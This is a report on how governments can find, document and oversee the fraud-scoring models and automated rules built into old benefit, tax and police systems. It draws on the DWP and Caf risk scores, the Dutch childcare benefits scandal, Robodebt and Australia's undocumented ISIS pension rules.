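# Adding oversight to machine learning already built into long-lived government IT systems

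## How machine learning came to sit inside old government systems

Agencies that pay benefits, collect taxes or keep police records depend on large computer systems, many of them decades old. Some of these systems now contain machine learning models, programs whose rules come from statistical patterns in past cases rather than from a programmer. Such a model may score benefit claims for the risk of overpayment, or compare a new photograph with millions of stored faces. An embedded model is one that works inside a larger government system and feeds its output into that system's decisions. The larger system is often a legacy system, an old IT system that the agency still depends on and finds costly or risky to change.

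Agencies installed many of these models before any law or policy required them to document, test or justify the models. To add oversight later, officials have to find each model, learn which rules apply to it, measure its mistakes, and then correct or remove it while the surrounding system continues to make payments or run police searches.

### One claim, from form to file

Suppose a tenant claims help with her rent. She reports her income, her rent and who lives with her, and those facts go into the system of record, the database the agency treats as authoritative for her claim. The system doesn't act on them until night because, like many legacy systems, it collects the day's changes and processes them as a sequence of batches. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending auditor, described this limitation in *Managing the risks of legacy ICT to public service delivery* (2013).

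During the overnight run, the system passes some fields from her record to the model, which returns a risk score, a number that ranks how likely her claim is to contain an error or fraud. Another piece of code flags the claim for a check if the score is above a threshold. The next morning, the claim is in the queue of a caseworker, who asks for payslips, decides whether the claim is sound and records the outcome. Months later, analysts use thousands of such outcomes to retrain the model, fitting it again to newer cases. The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) describes much the same process at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the UK's benefits ministry, with payment on hold during the human review.

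Real systems depart from this sketch. The French family benefit offices, known as Caf, pay about 13.8 million households and score every claimant household once a month. According to Caf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), inspectors receive a list of cases in descending order of score. They can depart from that order because they also use other information and plan their routes for home visits. There is no fixed cut-off score, so how far down the list the offices go depends on how many checks their staff can carry out.

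Caf also leaves out the last step of the loop. It fits the model to 12,000 randomly drawn files that inspectors checked, then freezes it for several years, because a model retrained on its own flags would learn mostly about the kinds of household it already flags and could entrench its own mistakes. But a frozen model can become outdated. Caf designed the previous version in 2018 using data from October 2015 to March 2017, and used it from late 2019 until January 2026, through reforms to two of the benefits concerned.

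New claimants of Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance on their first payment, and a model scores each request in real time. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official record from December 2025, states that the department retrains the model if its performance drops significantly or if a fairness assessment finds statistical disparities.

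Tax agencies do the same with returns instead of claims. A model scores each return for likely underpayment, auditors examine the returns with high scores, and the agency can use their findings to train the next version. Tax collection and risk assessment have long shared a system. For example, the UK's VAT system, which dates from 1973, was doing both when the National Audit Office examined it.

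A police face search, such as those UK forces run on the Police National Database, has the same parts. Software turns each stored photograph into a template, a numerical summary of the face that only the algorithm that made it can interpret. It does the same with the new image, compares the new template with those on file and gives each pair a similarity score. The system returns the faces that score above the threshold in ranked order, and an officer judges whether any is the right person.

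### What the threshold trades away

Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims contain an overpayment. The agency sets a threshold that flags 100 claims, and caseworkers find an overpayment in 30 of them. The other 70 are false positives, meaning claims the system flagged wrongly. Precision, the share of flagged claims that do contain an overpayment, is therefore 30 per cent. The model also missed 20 overpayments, which the agency can discover only by checking some unflagged claims.

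Now the agency raises the threshold so that only 40 claims pass it, and 20 of those contain an overpayment. Precision rises to 50 per cent and false positives fall from 70 to 20, but the model now misses 30 overpayments. No threshold removes both kinds of error, so choosing one is a policy decision even when a technician makes it. An agency can also truthfully report the first 70 false positives as 70 per cent of the people flagged or as about 7 per cent of the 950 people whose claims were right.

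Precision also depends on what the agency counts as a hit. Of the randomly selected French files, 18 per cent contained the kind of overpayment the model is meant to find, at least €600 over at least six months, so choosing files at random would achieve 18 per cent precision for that target. But Caf reports that only 7 per cent of the checks the model prompted in 2024 ended in a finding of fraud. The model would seem very poor as a fraud detector, but Caf says that most of its checks look for mistakes in declarations, whatever the motive.

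The British figure is harder to interpret. The Department for Work and Pensions says its advances model is around three times as effective as a random control group at identifying fraud risk. The comparison is useful, but a threefold gain could mean a rise from 1 correct flag in 100 to 3, or from 20 to 60. Of every 100 people flagged, 97 would be flagged wrongly in the first case and 40 in the second.

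### Learned models, fixed rules and data matching

Benefit systems ran automated checks long before they contained machine learning. Many of these checks are fixed rules written into code, such as stopping a payment if savings exceed a certain sum. The Australian National Audit Office found that ISIS, a welfare system with roots in the 1980s, has its eligibility rules hard-coded in this way. Data matching compares two sets of records and reports where they disagree, for instance when a claimant declares one wage and the tax office holds another. Counsel's *Good decision making AI ADM in welfare benefits*, an article for lawyers, also distinguishes the DWP's predictive model from the systems that look for discrepancies.

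A learned model estimates risk from characteristics that went together with errors in the past, rather than from a discrepancy of this kind. Caf has published the weights of the French model, which is a logistic regression, a standard statistical method in which each characteristic multiplies the odds of the outcome. For the period before a recent reform of income declarations, having a student child in the household multiplies the odds of a large overpayment by 1.5, and receiving more than €250 a month of the in-work benefit multiplies them by 2.7. Having both multiplies the odds by about four (1.5 × 2.7 = 4.05), so a risk of 10 per cent becomes one of about 31 per cent. The figure of 2.7 came from the 12,000 files, not from an official's decision, and it applies to every household receiving that much of the benefit, including those that have declared everything correctly.

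In practice the three kinds of check run side by side and sometimes use each other's results. For example, Caf's newer formula, a learned model, takes a data mismatch as an input. It multiplies the score by 2.9 for claimants who have repeatedly corrected their pre-filled income downwards by a substantial amount when no expert unit has reviewed the correction.

Of the 31.5 million checks in 2024, 92 per cent were automatic corrections after data exchanges with other bodies. The model accounted for 166,000 checks, under 1 per cent, but it prompted 46 per cent of officers' on-site inspections, the most intrusive kind of check. The total for 2025 was 29.2 million checks, according to Cnaf, the national fund above the local offices.

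Some of the best-documented failures of automated government involved fixed rules or data matching and no machine learning. They are still good evidence about embedded models, because rules, data matching and models all use the same records and send their results into the same queues and letters, so their errors reach people by the same route. The repair is also much the same. Someone has to find the component, work out how often it is wrong, change or stop it, and trace the people whose cases it affected.

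The older failures' lessons about delay, ownership and repayment apply well to machine learning, but their lessons about detecting errors apply less well. A lawyer can check a fixed rule against the statute, and a single case may show that the rule is unlawful for everyone in the same position. With a learned model, each false positive can look like bad luck, and the pattern appears only when somebody counts a large number of cases. A model can also lose accuracy while its code stays the same, because the claimants or the benefit rules have changed, a problem engineers call drift.

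### Why agencies add a module instead of rebuilding

In 2013 the National Audit Office compared four public services and found three strategies: leave the old system alone, keep it and add to it, or replace most of it. The two largest services, VAT collection and the state pension, had each kept the old core and built interfaces from it to newer systems. Machine learning fits easily into that strategy because a model only needs to read some fields and return a number, and the code that calculates and pays the money can stay unchanged.

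The gain can also come quickly. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) added a machine learning model to the channel that Universal Credit claimants use to write to their case managers. The department's *Urgent Journal Messages* describes how the model predicts from the words of a message whether someone may be at risk of harm. Staff previously flagged such messages by hand, which took over 24 hours, according to PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025).

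Rebuilding has a much worse record. The National Audit Office's *Government's approach to technology suppliers* (2025) reviewed five large British programmes, including Universal Credit and a new police data service. Combined, they ran at least 29 years late and more than £3 billion over forecast, and departments had to keep their legacy systems running in the meantime. According to the National Audit Office's *National Savings and Investments business transformation programme* (2025), National Savings and Investments, the state savings bank, had spent £111 million on its own programme by March 2024 without modernising any live service.

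The United States has had a similar experience. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, named ten critical systems that needed replacing. GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) reports that agencies had finished replacing three of them by February 2025.

AI may change this calculation, since it can now help translate old code. GAO's *Inside IRS Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes how the US tax agency is trying tools for this, though an employee complained to Government Executive (2026) that staff did not yet have the right ones. Even with AI's help, the US Social Security Administration expected its upgrade to take three years and cost about $1 billion, according to an unnamed source in Insurance Journal's *The Race to Fix Aging Computer Systems Heats Up With AI's Help* (2025).

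The old systems therefore stay in use. The US government spends more than $100 billion a year on IT and cybersecurity, about 80 per cent of it on running and maintaining existing systems. The 11 federal systems that GAO now considers most in need of modernisation are between 23 and 60 years old. Eight use outdated programming languages and seven have known security weaknesses. In November 2026, *Old government tech poses cybersecurity risks, warns GAO official* (Siefken and Fadel, 2026) reported that the government was spending billions to keep old technology running.

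The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025) estimates that legacy technology made up 28 per cent of Britain's central government systems in 2024, up from 26 per cent a year earlier, and between 10 and 70 per cent of systems in police forces. According to the review, upkeep often costs three to four times as much as for a modern alternative. The Audit Office of South Australia's *Review of legacy ICT systems* (2026) counted 195 legacy applications among 812, and 148 of the 195 were key to the agency's business.

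A system's age is only a rough guide to whether it has legacy problems. Universal Credit is far younger than the systems on GAO's list. One British licensing system went live in 2007 and had the faults of a legacy system by 2013, because nobody had been able to adapt it as needs changed. The National Audit Office found that the much older VAT and pension systems ran reliably, and thought agencies could safely extend the lives of well-managed systems.

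Each added interface makes the next change slower, and changes to the pension system took up to 18 months from planning to deployment. A model embedded in such a system is subject to the same delays. Data scientists may be able to fit a better version in weeks, but the fields it reads and the queue it feeds belong to code that few people still understand.

### What counts as oversight

For an embedded model, oversight comes down to five things that an outsider can check:

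1. The agency knows that the model exists.
2. A named person or office answers for it.
3. Someone measures its errors.
4. Someone has the power and the technical means to change it or stop it.
5. People affected by its results can contest them.

Audits suggest that the first point, knowing that a model exists, cannot be taken for granted. South Australia's auditors found incomplete inventories of legacy applications. In the British review, around 15 per cent of respondents could not estimate the size of their legacy estate, and the Government Digital Service's *Understanding our digital systems* shows that a plan to gather fuller data slipped from June to autumn 2026. An agency without a full list of its systems is unlikely to have a full list of the models inside them, since a model may be one program among thousands. Knowing that a model exists also does not settle the other four points.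 The US tax agency has hundreds of uses of AI and has not yet assessed the risks of some of them, according to Cohn (2026), in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*.

The DWP's advances model does fairly well on this list. The department has published a record of the model, which names the head of its risk and intelligence service as the responsible owner. It measures the model against randomly chosen requests, and mixes those with the flagged ones without telling staff which are which, so that a high score cannot sway the decision. It has stated when it will retrain the model, although the record gives no error level at which it would switch the model off. Outsiders can verify less than this suggests, because the department withholds the model's design, its training data and how often it runs.

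The fifth point is the weakest. A claimant who is refused an advance can appeal in the ordinary way or ask again, but the Department for Work and Pensions provides no separate process for challenging the model. The employee who refuses the request does not know whether a score prompted the check, so the claimant is unlikely to learn this from the employee. In France, 25 organisations, including the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, have asked the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, to ban the family benefit score.

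## Why two benefit failures took years to stop

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Australia's Robodebt scheme are well-documented cases of agencies that kept using a faulty system for years after the first internal warning. The Dutch tax administration combined a learned model with a fraud list and database searches. Robodebt used a fixed rule and involved no machine learning.

### How the Dutch model scored parents

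Toeslagen, the benefits branch of the Dutch tax administration, pays about 583,000 households an allowance towards childcare. It pays in advance, before staff can check the claim, and takes money back later if the claim was wrong. This gets money to parents quickly but is easy to abuse. One criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected allowances in their names. The case led the agency to focus more on fighting fraud.

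The fullest account of the model is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, which the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) published in July 2020. From 2013 the benefits agency trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare. Training produced a scorecard with points for each indicator, which were used to give every application a risk score between 0 and 1. Each month, staff manually checked the 100 highest-scoring applications.

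One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. Not being Dutch raised the score, though not enough on its own to put an applicant at the top of the ranking. Nationality is relevant to entitlement because foreigners qualify only if they live in the country lawfully, but the indicator ignored residence status. A Polish mother registered with her municipality, or a Ghanaian father with a valid permit, scored as riskier than a Dutch parent with the same right to the allowance. The authority concluded that the agency could have combined nationality with residence status, and that the indicator it used was discriminatory.

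The agency had included the nationality indicator because of what earlier checks had found, according to the finance minister's statement in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021). Past enforcement therefore influenced who would be checked next. The agency removed the indicator in October 2018 because nationality no longer improved the model's predictions when staff retrained it, not because anyone had objected. Without a rule against using nationality, a later retraining could have brought the indicator back.

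### From a flag to a demand for everything

A high score held up the draft decision, and often the payment, while an employee checked the details or asked the parents for documents. It did not create a debt by itself. The employee could not see which indicators had produced the score, and so had to check everything instead of, for example, just the address of a family that lived suspiciously far from its nursery.

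The outcome then depended on how the agency applied benefit law. Until late 2019 the agency, with the support of the highest administrative court, treated the allowance as all or nothing. Parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare bill could lose the whole year's allowance. If a family had received €12,000 in advances and had no proof of paying €600 of its own share, the agency could demand the full €12,000 back.

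Officials call this setting the allowance to zero, and they still do it when they cannot establish that any childcare took place. The finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën) reports 4,500 such cases for 2020. Some demands were very large. Van Nispen (2024), presenting the report of a parliamentary inquiry as its chair, described a letter telling Dulce Gonçalves Tavares to repay €125,000.

The tax administration also kept a fraud list, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV). Between November 2013 and February 2020 it processed more than 540,000 fraud signals and information requests about more than 270,000 people, hundreds of them children, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2022). Some of these people had committed fraud, but others were listed on a suspicion that nobody had properly investigated. When an investigation cleared someone, staff often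 failed to record the result, so the suspicion remained.

An entry on the list could lead to closer checks on a tax return or the refusal of an allowance. The tax administration also automatically refused some requests for a payment plan because the person was on the list, so a family that owed a year's allowance could lose the chance to pay in instalments. Staff consulted the list when they built risk models and regularly exported parts of it for colleagues who had no access. The tax administration also shared data from it with other public bodies and private organisations. It did not tell people that they were on the list, even when they asked to see their data.

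### The Dutch warnings

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, who coordinated professional standards at the tax administration, wrote a memo about parents caught up in a fraud investigation called Hawaii. She advised the agency to compensate them, but it did not. The memo came to light only during a parliamentary inquiry in 2020, according to the record of a later debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house. *Aandachtspunten bij het PwC-rapport memo-Palmen* (Tweede Kamer, 2022), a review by members of parliament, found that the inquiry had not received the memo when it demanded documents, and neither had an official advisory committee that reported in 2019 and 2020. The committee had criticised the harshness of the system without calling anyone's conduct blameworthy, and the members thought the memo would have made a difference.

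In April 2017, a month after the memo, an informant told the data protection authority that the agency recorded Dutch parents' second nationalities. The informant also suspected that it checked foreign parents more often. In July the tax administration told the authority that it had no data on second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In August the National Ombudsman publicly concluded that the agency was disproportionately harsh on parents. The agency's director withdrew the July answer in April 2019, calling it partly wrong and partly incomplete.

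The tax administration itself assessed the fraud list's privacy risks and concluded in January 2019 that the list broke data protection law. It kept using the list for another 13 months. It did not ask its data protection officer for advice until more than a year after the assessment, when journalists had begun asking questions.

In December 2020 the inquiry published its report, Tweede Kamer's *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"). The data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million in November 2021 for the unlawful use of nationality, and €3.7 million in April 2022 for the fraud list. The minister did not dispute either set of findings.

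### How Robodebt invented debts

Robodebt started in 2015. Australia's Department of Human Services checked the income that benefit recipients had reported against tax office records, going back to the 2010–11 financial year. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax figures typically covered a whole year, so the department spread the year's total evenly over 26 fortnights, a method called income averaging.

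Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year. She truthfully reports no income while on benefit. Averaging divides her A$26,000 by 26 and assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. She therefore appears to have concealed A$13,000 of income.

Suppose her benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. An income of A$1,000 would reduce it by A$450 each fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, the system calculates a debt of A$5,850, although she was entitled to all of the A$6,500 she received.

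Suppose her neighbour actually earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hid it while claiming for half the year. The calculation would again produce a debt of A$5,850. Payslips would distinguish the two women, whose yearly totals are the same. The department left it to people to produce that evidence, and used the average if they did not.

Robodebt wrongly took A$721 million from around 400,000 people, according to SBS's *Robodebt referrals will not be pursued by federal corruption watchdog*. That is an average of about A$1,800 per person.

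### The Australian warnings

In November 2014, before the scheme began, the Department of Social Services, a separate department responsible for benefits policy, received advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to the legal magazine LSJ. The Royal Commission that later investigated Robodebt found no evidence that this advice reached Human Services at the time. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 while the proposal was on its way to Cabinet.

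From 2016, people began to win cases at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. In *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Shorten, speaking as the responsible minister, told parliament that the tribunal had made a series of decisions questioning the legal basis for averaging. The department rejected the tribunal's reasoning and kept averaging, but it did not appeal. According to The Canberra Times, an appeal would have made the cases public. Without one, few people could learn how often the department was losing.

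APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, another senior official, intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2017 investigation. Mark Gladman, a lawyer at Human Services, testified that he had raised concerns in 2017. InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023) reports that Royal Commissioner Catherine Holmes called the official legal advice on averaging "about as lame as you can get". In 2018 the head of Human Services raised doubts about the scheme's lawfulness with the department's chief lawyer.

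In March 2019 government solicitors gave the department advice on a debt that Madeleine Masterton was challenging in the Federal Court. InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) reports that the department then dropped her debt and so avoided a ruling on averaging. The department kept the scheme going for months after learning that the scheme was probably unlawful. In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts from averaging alone, and the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful.

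### The delays in months

The Dutch case has no single end date because its parts stopped at different times. The table uses the closure of the fraud list as the end date for the whole case and shows two of its parts separately.

| System | First known internal warning | First outside finding | Stop | Internal warning to stop | Outside finding to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch case as a whole | March 2017 | August 2017 | February 2020 | 35 months | 30 months |
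| Dutch fraud list (FSV) | January 2019 | October 2021 | February 2020 | 13 months | Found 20 months after the stop |
| Nationality in the Dutch model | None published | July 2020 | October 2018 | Unknown | Found 21 months after the stop |
| Robodebt | November 2014 | 2016 | November 2019 | 60 months | 35 to 46 months |

The data protection authority reached its conclusions about the fraud list and the nationality indicator only after the tax administration had stopped using them. Its findings established what had happened and who was responsible, but did not end the practice sooner. Australia's tribunal issued rulings years before the scheme there ended, but each ruling bound the department only in that person's case.

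### What held up correction

Data was hard to remove once it had been copied. The Dutch population register recorded the second nationalities of Dutch citizens until a new law ended the practice in January 2014. Overnight updates had carried this data into a database shared across the tax administration, and from there into the benefit system. The tax administration cleaned its shared database in July 2015 but left the copies in the benefit system, where 110,000 Dutch citizens still had a second nationality on file in January 2020. Technicians removed the copies in stages through scheduled software releases and finished on 30 June 2020, almost six and a half years after the law changed. Exports from the fraud list were even harder to trace, because the tax administration had not kept proper logs of who used the data.

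Missing records made it hard to establish even basic facts, and an agency that does not know why it suspected someone cannot easily tell whether it was wrong. The tax administration said the model had used nationality since 2013, but it had not documented any training before March 2016. The authority could therefore confirm the practice only from that month, so its finding left out two to three years. An employee had also deleted the results of database searches by nationality, citing privacy law. By April 2022, about 200,000 people had received a letter about their place on the fraud list, but only about 100,000 had learned why they were on it.

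Both agencies made citizens prove their innocence, which also hid the agencies' mistakes. An Australian who had lost her payslips from 2011 might pay, and her false debt would then look like a successful recovery. Only people who had kept their papers and had the energy to fight could show that the method was wrong, so there would always be fewer successful challenges than errors.

The Australian government also had a financial reason not to examine the scheme closely. Robodebt was a savings proposal in the 2015 budget, and later budgets expanded it, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The government was counting on the recoveries before it had sent most of the letters. Admitting that averaging was unlawful would have left a shortfall in its forecasts and raised the question of refunds. The Dutch decisions describe political pressure to fight fraud but no comparable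 savings target.

No single official was clearly responsible for either system. In Australia, one department ran the scheme, while another was responsible for the law and held the advice against the scheme. In the Netherlands, the tax administration gave the wrong answer in July 2017, and the head of its benefits branch corrected it. The people who wrote that answer may not have known what was in the branch's systems, or they may have known and hidden it. The authority did not say which, but if the model had had a named owner, not knowing would have been hard to excuse.

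Unlawful design made correction more expensive. An agency can fix a programming bug and recalculate the affected cases, but admitting in one person's case that the whole method is unlawful invites everyone else to ask for their money back. That helps explain why the Australian department dropped Masterton's debt but kept the scheme. Both countries eventually had to set up repayment programs.

Wrong answers to outside investigators may have caused the longest delays. In 2017 both the Dutch data protection authority and the Australian Ombudsman received false information about the systems they were examining. The Dutch answer went uncorrected for 21 of the 39 months between the first tip and the authority's report. Neither watchdog could easily check the information, because the evidence was inside the agency's own systems. The Australian Ombudsman was found to have been deliberately deceived,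 but the Dutch authority made no finding about intent.

### Was the software really to blame?

Many people think harsh law and policy were mainly at fault, and there is a lot of evidence for this. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", Tweede Kamer, 2024) is the report of a second Dutch parliamentary inquiry, and its first conclusion is that wrong choices in making, applying and changing legislation laid the basis for much of the misery. The all-or-nothing rule could ruin a family whether a model, a tip or a random check had picked out its claim.

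Amnesty International puts more weight on the algorithm. Its report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) examines how the Dutch agency used the model, and its summary, *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), attributes false fraud accusations against tens of thousands of parents to racial profiling in the model's design. The authority's findings support the charge of discrimination, but the numbers don't support the idea that the model selected most of the victims. At 100 applications a month, staff would have checked about 3,100 between March 2016 and October 2018, and only 8,400 even over seven full years.

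Those totals may be somewhat low, because the agency also said that staff in principle checked every application with a score above 0.8. But parents also came under suspicion in other ways. The anti-fraud team often investigated whole childcare organisations and looked up the nationality and other details of the parents who used them. It sometimes looked up the parents' risk scores too, so the model could add to an existing suspicion.

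Robodebt fits the argument less well. The law required the department to use people's actual income, and the department ignored it, so the law was not the problem. The policy was harsh, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) records that Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". An official could have made the same mistake by hand, but software let the department repeat it for hundreds of thousands of people.

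In the Dutch case, policy seems to explain most of the harm to each family. If the repayment rule had been proportionate, the model would still have subjected foreign parents to more checks, but a missing receipt would have cost them a few hundred euros rather than a year's allowance. Without the model, other families would have faced the same ruinous demands under the harsh rule. Policy explains less of the delay, because a proportionate rule would not have deleted old nationality data or removed a name from an exported spreadsheet.

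The technical work has also continued long after the political consequences. In July 2025 the Ministerie van Financiën (2025) sent parliament the authority's investigation of another tax database, the Risico Analyse Model, which staff could search freely and export data from. The authority was also investigating six similar systems. A month later, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) urgently asked the tax administration for a plan to test its automated selection tools. The plan arrived on 1 December 2025, almost six years after the fraud list closed, and the authority sent its assessment in February 2026.

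## Finding the models in use and rebuilding their records

An agency has to find its selection tools before it can test them. The search has to cover anything that scores, ranks or selects people, whatever the agency calls it. If officials ask each department only for its "AI", they will hear about a new chatbot but miss a fifteen-year-old fraud-scoring model. Suppliers sold many older models as "analytics" or "profiling", and staff may know a model only by a name for its output, such as "the Monday list".

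### Searching for models nobody listed

Contracts are the easiest place to start because purchasing staff keep them together. Useful search terms include "risk scoring", "prioritisation" and "matching". But a contract search misses models that the agency's own analysts built and features that a supplier added in a later update. Models built in-house are common in Canada, where *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that federal bodies had built 43 per cent of the systems in the government's AI register themselves and had got 38 per cent from outside suppliers.

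The overnight schedule is a better guide to models built in-house. It lists every program the system runs in its nightly batches, and an engineer can look for programs that read dozens of fields about each person and write back one number. This search misses models that run on request, such as the British model that scores benefit advances in real time. It also misses models run by hand, such as one an analyst runs once a month before emailing the results.

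Records of data transfers show where copies of personal data go and what comes back, which can reveal a model running on a supplier's or another agency's servers. They don't help if the model runs inside the same application as the data, or if nobody kept proper logs, as with the exports from the Dutch fraud list.

Engineers can also search the database for model scores. Field names in a system from the 1980s may be cryptic abbreviations, so it helps to look at the values. A field that holds a number between 0 and 1 for every claimant, and changes each month, is probably a risk score. This search will miss models that store only a yes or no, or only reorder a queue. Some of the fields it finds will be left over from models that stopped running years ago.

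Finally, someone should ask caseworkers where their lists come from and why a particular name is at the top. They often know about spreadsheets that no inventory lists. But they can't report what the agency hides from them. British staff who handle benefit advances, for example, do not know which cases the model flagged. Caseworkers also never see the cases that a model removes. Canada's employment department uses machine learning to find employment insurance cases in which a recalculation would change nothing. If the model is wrong about someone, that person's case may never reach a caseworker.

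Comparing two searches gives a rough idea of how many models are still missing. Suppose the database search finds 20 models, interviews find 15, and 10 models are on both lists. The interviews found 10 of the 20 models in the database search, or half. If they also found half of all models, there are about 30. The two searches together found 25, so about five are missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to find the same prominent models, and both may be unable to find a model on a supplier's server.

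### What public registers leave out

Outsiders can't search an agency's servers, so they usually start with a public register. Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025, and Das and colleagues analysed all 409 entries. They counted the answers in fixed fields, such as who developed each system, then coded the written descriptions for what these revealed about the algorithm, the office procedures around it and the judgement of the staff who use it. They also treated missing information as a finding.

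Only 42 of more than 200 federal bodies appear in the register, and readers can't tell whether the others have no AI or haven't looked for it. A signed statement from each body that had searched and found none would resolve this with little effort. About 39 per cent of the listed systems, or roughly 160, were in production, and 44 per cent were still in development. Nearly a quarter of the entries did not specify what data the system uses.

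Government employees are the intended users of about 86 per cent of the systems, but some of these systems still affect the public. Border officers, for example, use the Canada Border Services Agency's Fuzzy Search to flag high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. Its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review a flag, so a traveller can't learn whether a flag is a hint or automatically leads to a check.

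The entries also rarely describe how staff learn to use a system, and many do not mention that it can be wrong. Chinook, a tool that immigration officials use to process visa applications, does not appear by name. It may be in the register under another name, or officials may not count it as AI. The Starling Centre at Western University, which Das and colleagues cite, found published government assessments for only 4 per cent of 303 automated tools.

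The study's counts are solid because they come straight from the register's fields. Its conclusions about the descriptions depend more on the researchers' interpretation, and the researchers did not measure how often different coders agreed. The study also cannot show that border officers lack training, only that the register contains no mention of any.

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard calls for public bodies to provide a more detailed record of each tool. The Department for Work and Pensions' record of its advances model follows this standard but leaves out the training data. The Netherlands has had a national algorithm register since December 2022, and US federal agencies publish inventories that label some uses as higher-risk. In all these schemes, agencies describe their own systems. If the Dutch tax administration had filled in a register in 2017, it might well have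 repeated the false answer it gave the data protection authority that year. A register is good evidence that the systems it lists exist, but weak evidence that an agency has no others.

### The least a record should contain

Once a search finds a model, someone has to write down enough for a newcomer to take charge of it.

| Entry | What to write down | Where to look if nobody knows |
|---|---|---|
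| Purpose and legal basis | What the model selects people for, and the law that allows it | Business case, budget papers, old legal advice |
| Owner | A named post with the power to stop the model | Whoever pays for it or approves changes |
| Version | Which file is running, and since when | Release notes, file dates on the live server |
| Training data | Which cases, from which dates, and how staff chose them | Analysts' folders, backups, the supplier's project reports |
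| Inputs | Every field the model reads, and what its codes mean | The program that prepares the data for the model |
| Threshold | The number, who set it and why | Configuration files, minutes, staffing plans |
| Downstream users | Every queue, report and agency that receives the score | Transfer logs, database permissions |
| Known errors | Faults, complaints and lost appeals | Helpdesk tickets, tribunal decisions |
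| How to stop it | The steps, who can take them, and what happens to waiting cases | Operations staff, then a trial in a copy of the system |

The table includes staffing plans because the number of available inspectors often determines the threshold, as it does in France. The list of downstream users matters because another office may keep using copied scores after the model has stopped running.

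Each entry should also show whether it is based on a document, someone's memory or a guess. Some entries will have to be marked "unknown". This is better than inventing a plausible reason why an official chose a threshold in 2014, because the next reader would take that reason as fact.

### Forty years of rules in ISIS

Services Australia, the successor to the department that ran Robodebt, has agreed to rebuild part of such a record for ISIS, its core welfare system. ISIS calculates the age pension, which 2.67 million people receive. It uses fixed rules, not a learned model, but rebuilding its record involves much of the same work. According to the Australian National Audit Office's *Administration of the Age Pension* (2026), the agency told auditors in November 2024 that it had "no available documentation that lists the business rules for age pension" in the system.

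The agency had already tried to document the rules in ISIS. Staff wrote full specifications for only some parts of the system because of the cost, and the agency relied on employees who knew the code. In 2016 it tried to extract the rules from the code, and in late 2019 it hired a contractor to analyse the code while building a new calculator. The calculator was part of a programme to replace ISIS. The Australian National Audit Office reports that the programme was originally estimated to cost A$1.5 billion. In a 2022 pilot, the new calculator could not assess age pensions accurately, and the lack of written rules probably contributed. In 2023 the agency stopped trying to retire ISIS.

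It then needed a plan for the risks of keeping the old system. By September 2024 it had completed 8 of the plan's 25 measures and only a quarter of its work on gaps in knowledge and documentation. In November 2024 it nevertheless closed the recommendation to manage these risks, and in the same month it told the auditors that the pension rules were undocumented.

One error illustrates the harm this gap can cause. A software release in June 2010 probably caused ISIS to ignore some people's superannuation (retirement savings) when they moved to the age pension from another benefit. A case came to light in May 2019. The agency released a fix that December, but the problem came back, and the agency did not fix it properly until December 2022. It then identified 175,032 pensioners affected since 2010 and waived 26,409 overpayments worth A$19.8 million, an average of about A$750 each.

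The agency's regular sample reviews, which have recently covered more than 3,000 pensioners a year, never found the error. The agency had trained its staff to trust the system's calculations and had given them little practice doing the sums by hand. It also had no process for calculating pensions independently of ISIS. A written rule with a worked example would have given staff something to compare with the system's result.

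For example, under the rule for income from savings, the agency has assumed since September 2025 that a single person's financial assets earn 0.75 per cent a year on the first A$64,200 and 2.75 per cent on the rest, whatever they actually earn. If an applicant has A$300,000 in savings and A$200,000 in superannuation, and the rule covers both, her assumed income is A$481.50 plus 2.75 per cent of A$435,800, or A$12,466. If the system produces A$6,966 instead, the A$5,500 difference is exactly 2.75 per cent of her superannuation, so the tester knows the system left it out.

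To document ISIS, staff would have to find each rule in the code, match it to the law and its start date, and compare the result with real payments. AI tools can speed up reading old code, but when the code and the description disagree, someone still has to decide which is wrong.

In response to the audit, Services Australia agreed to document the pension rules and check the rates that its automated processes produce. It had made a similar promise to finish assessing the risks of all its automated processes by the end of 2024, but it had not done so by May 2025 and could not give the Australian National Audit Office a new date.

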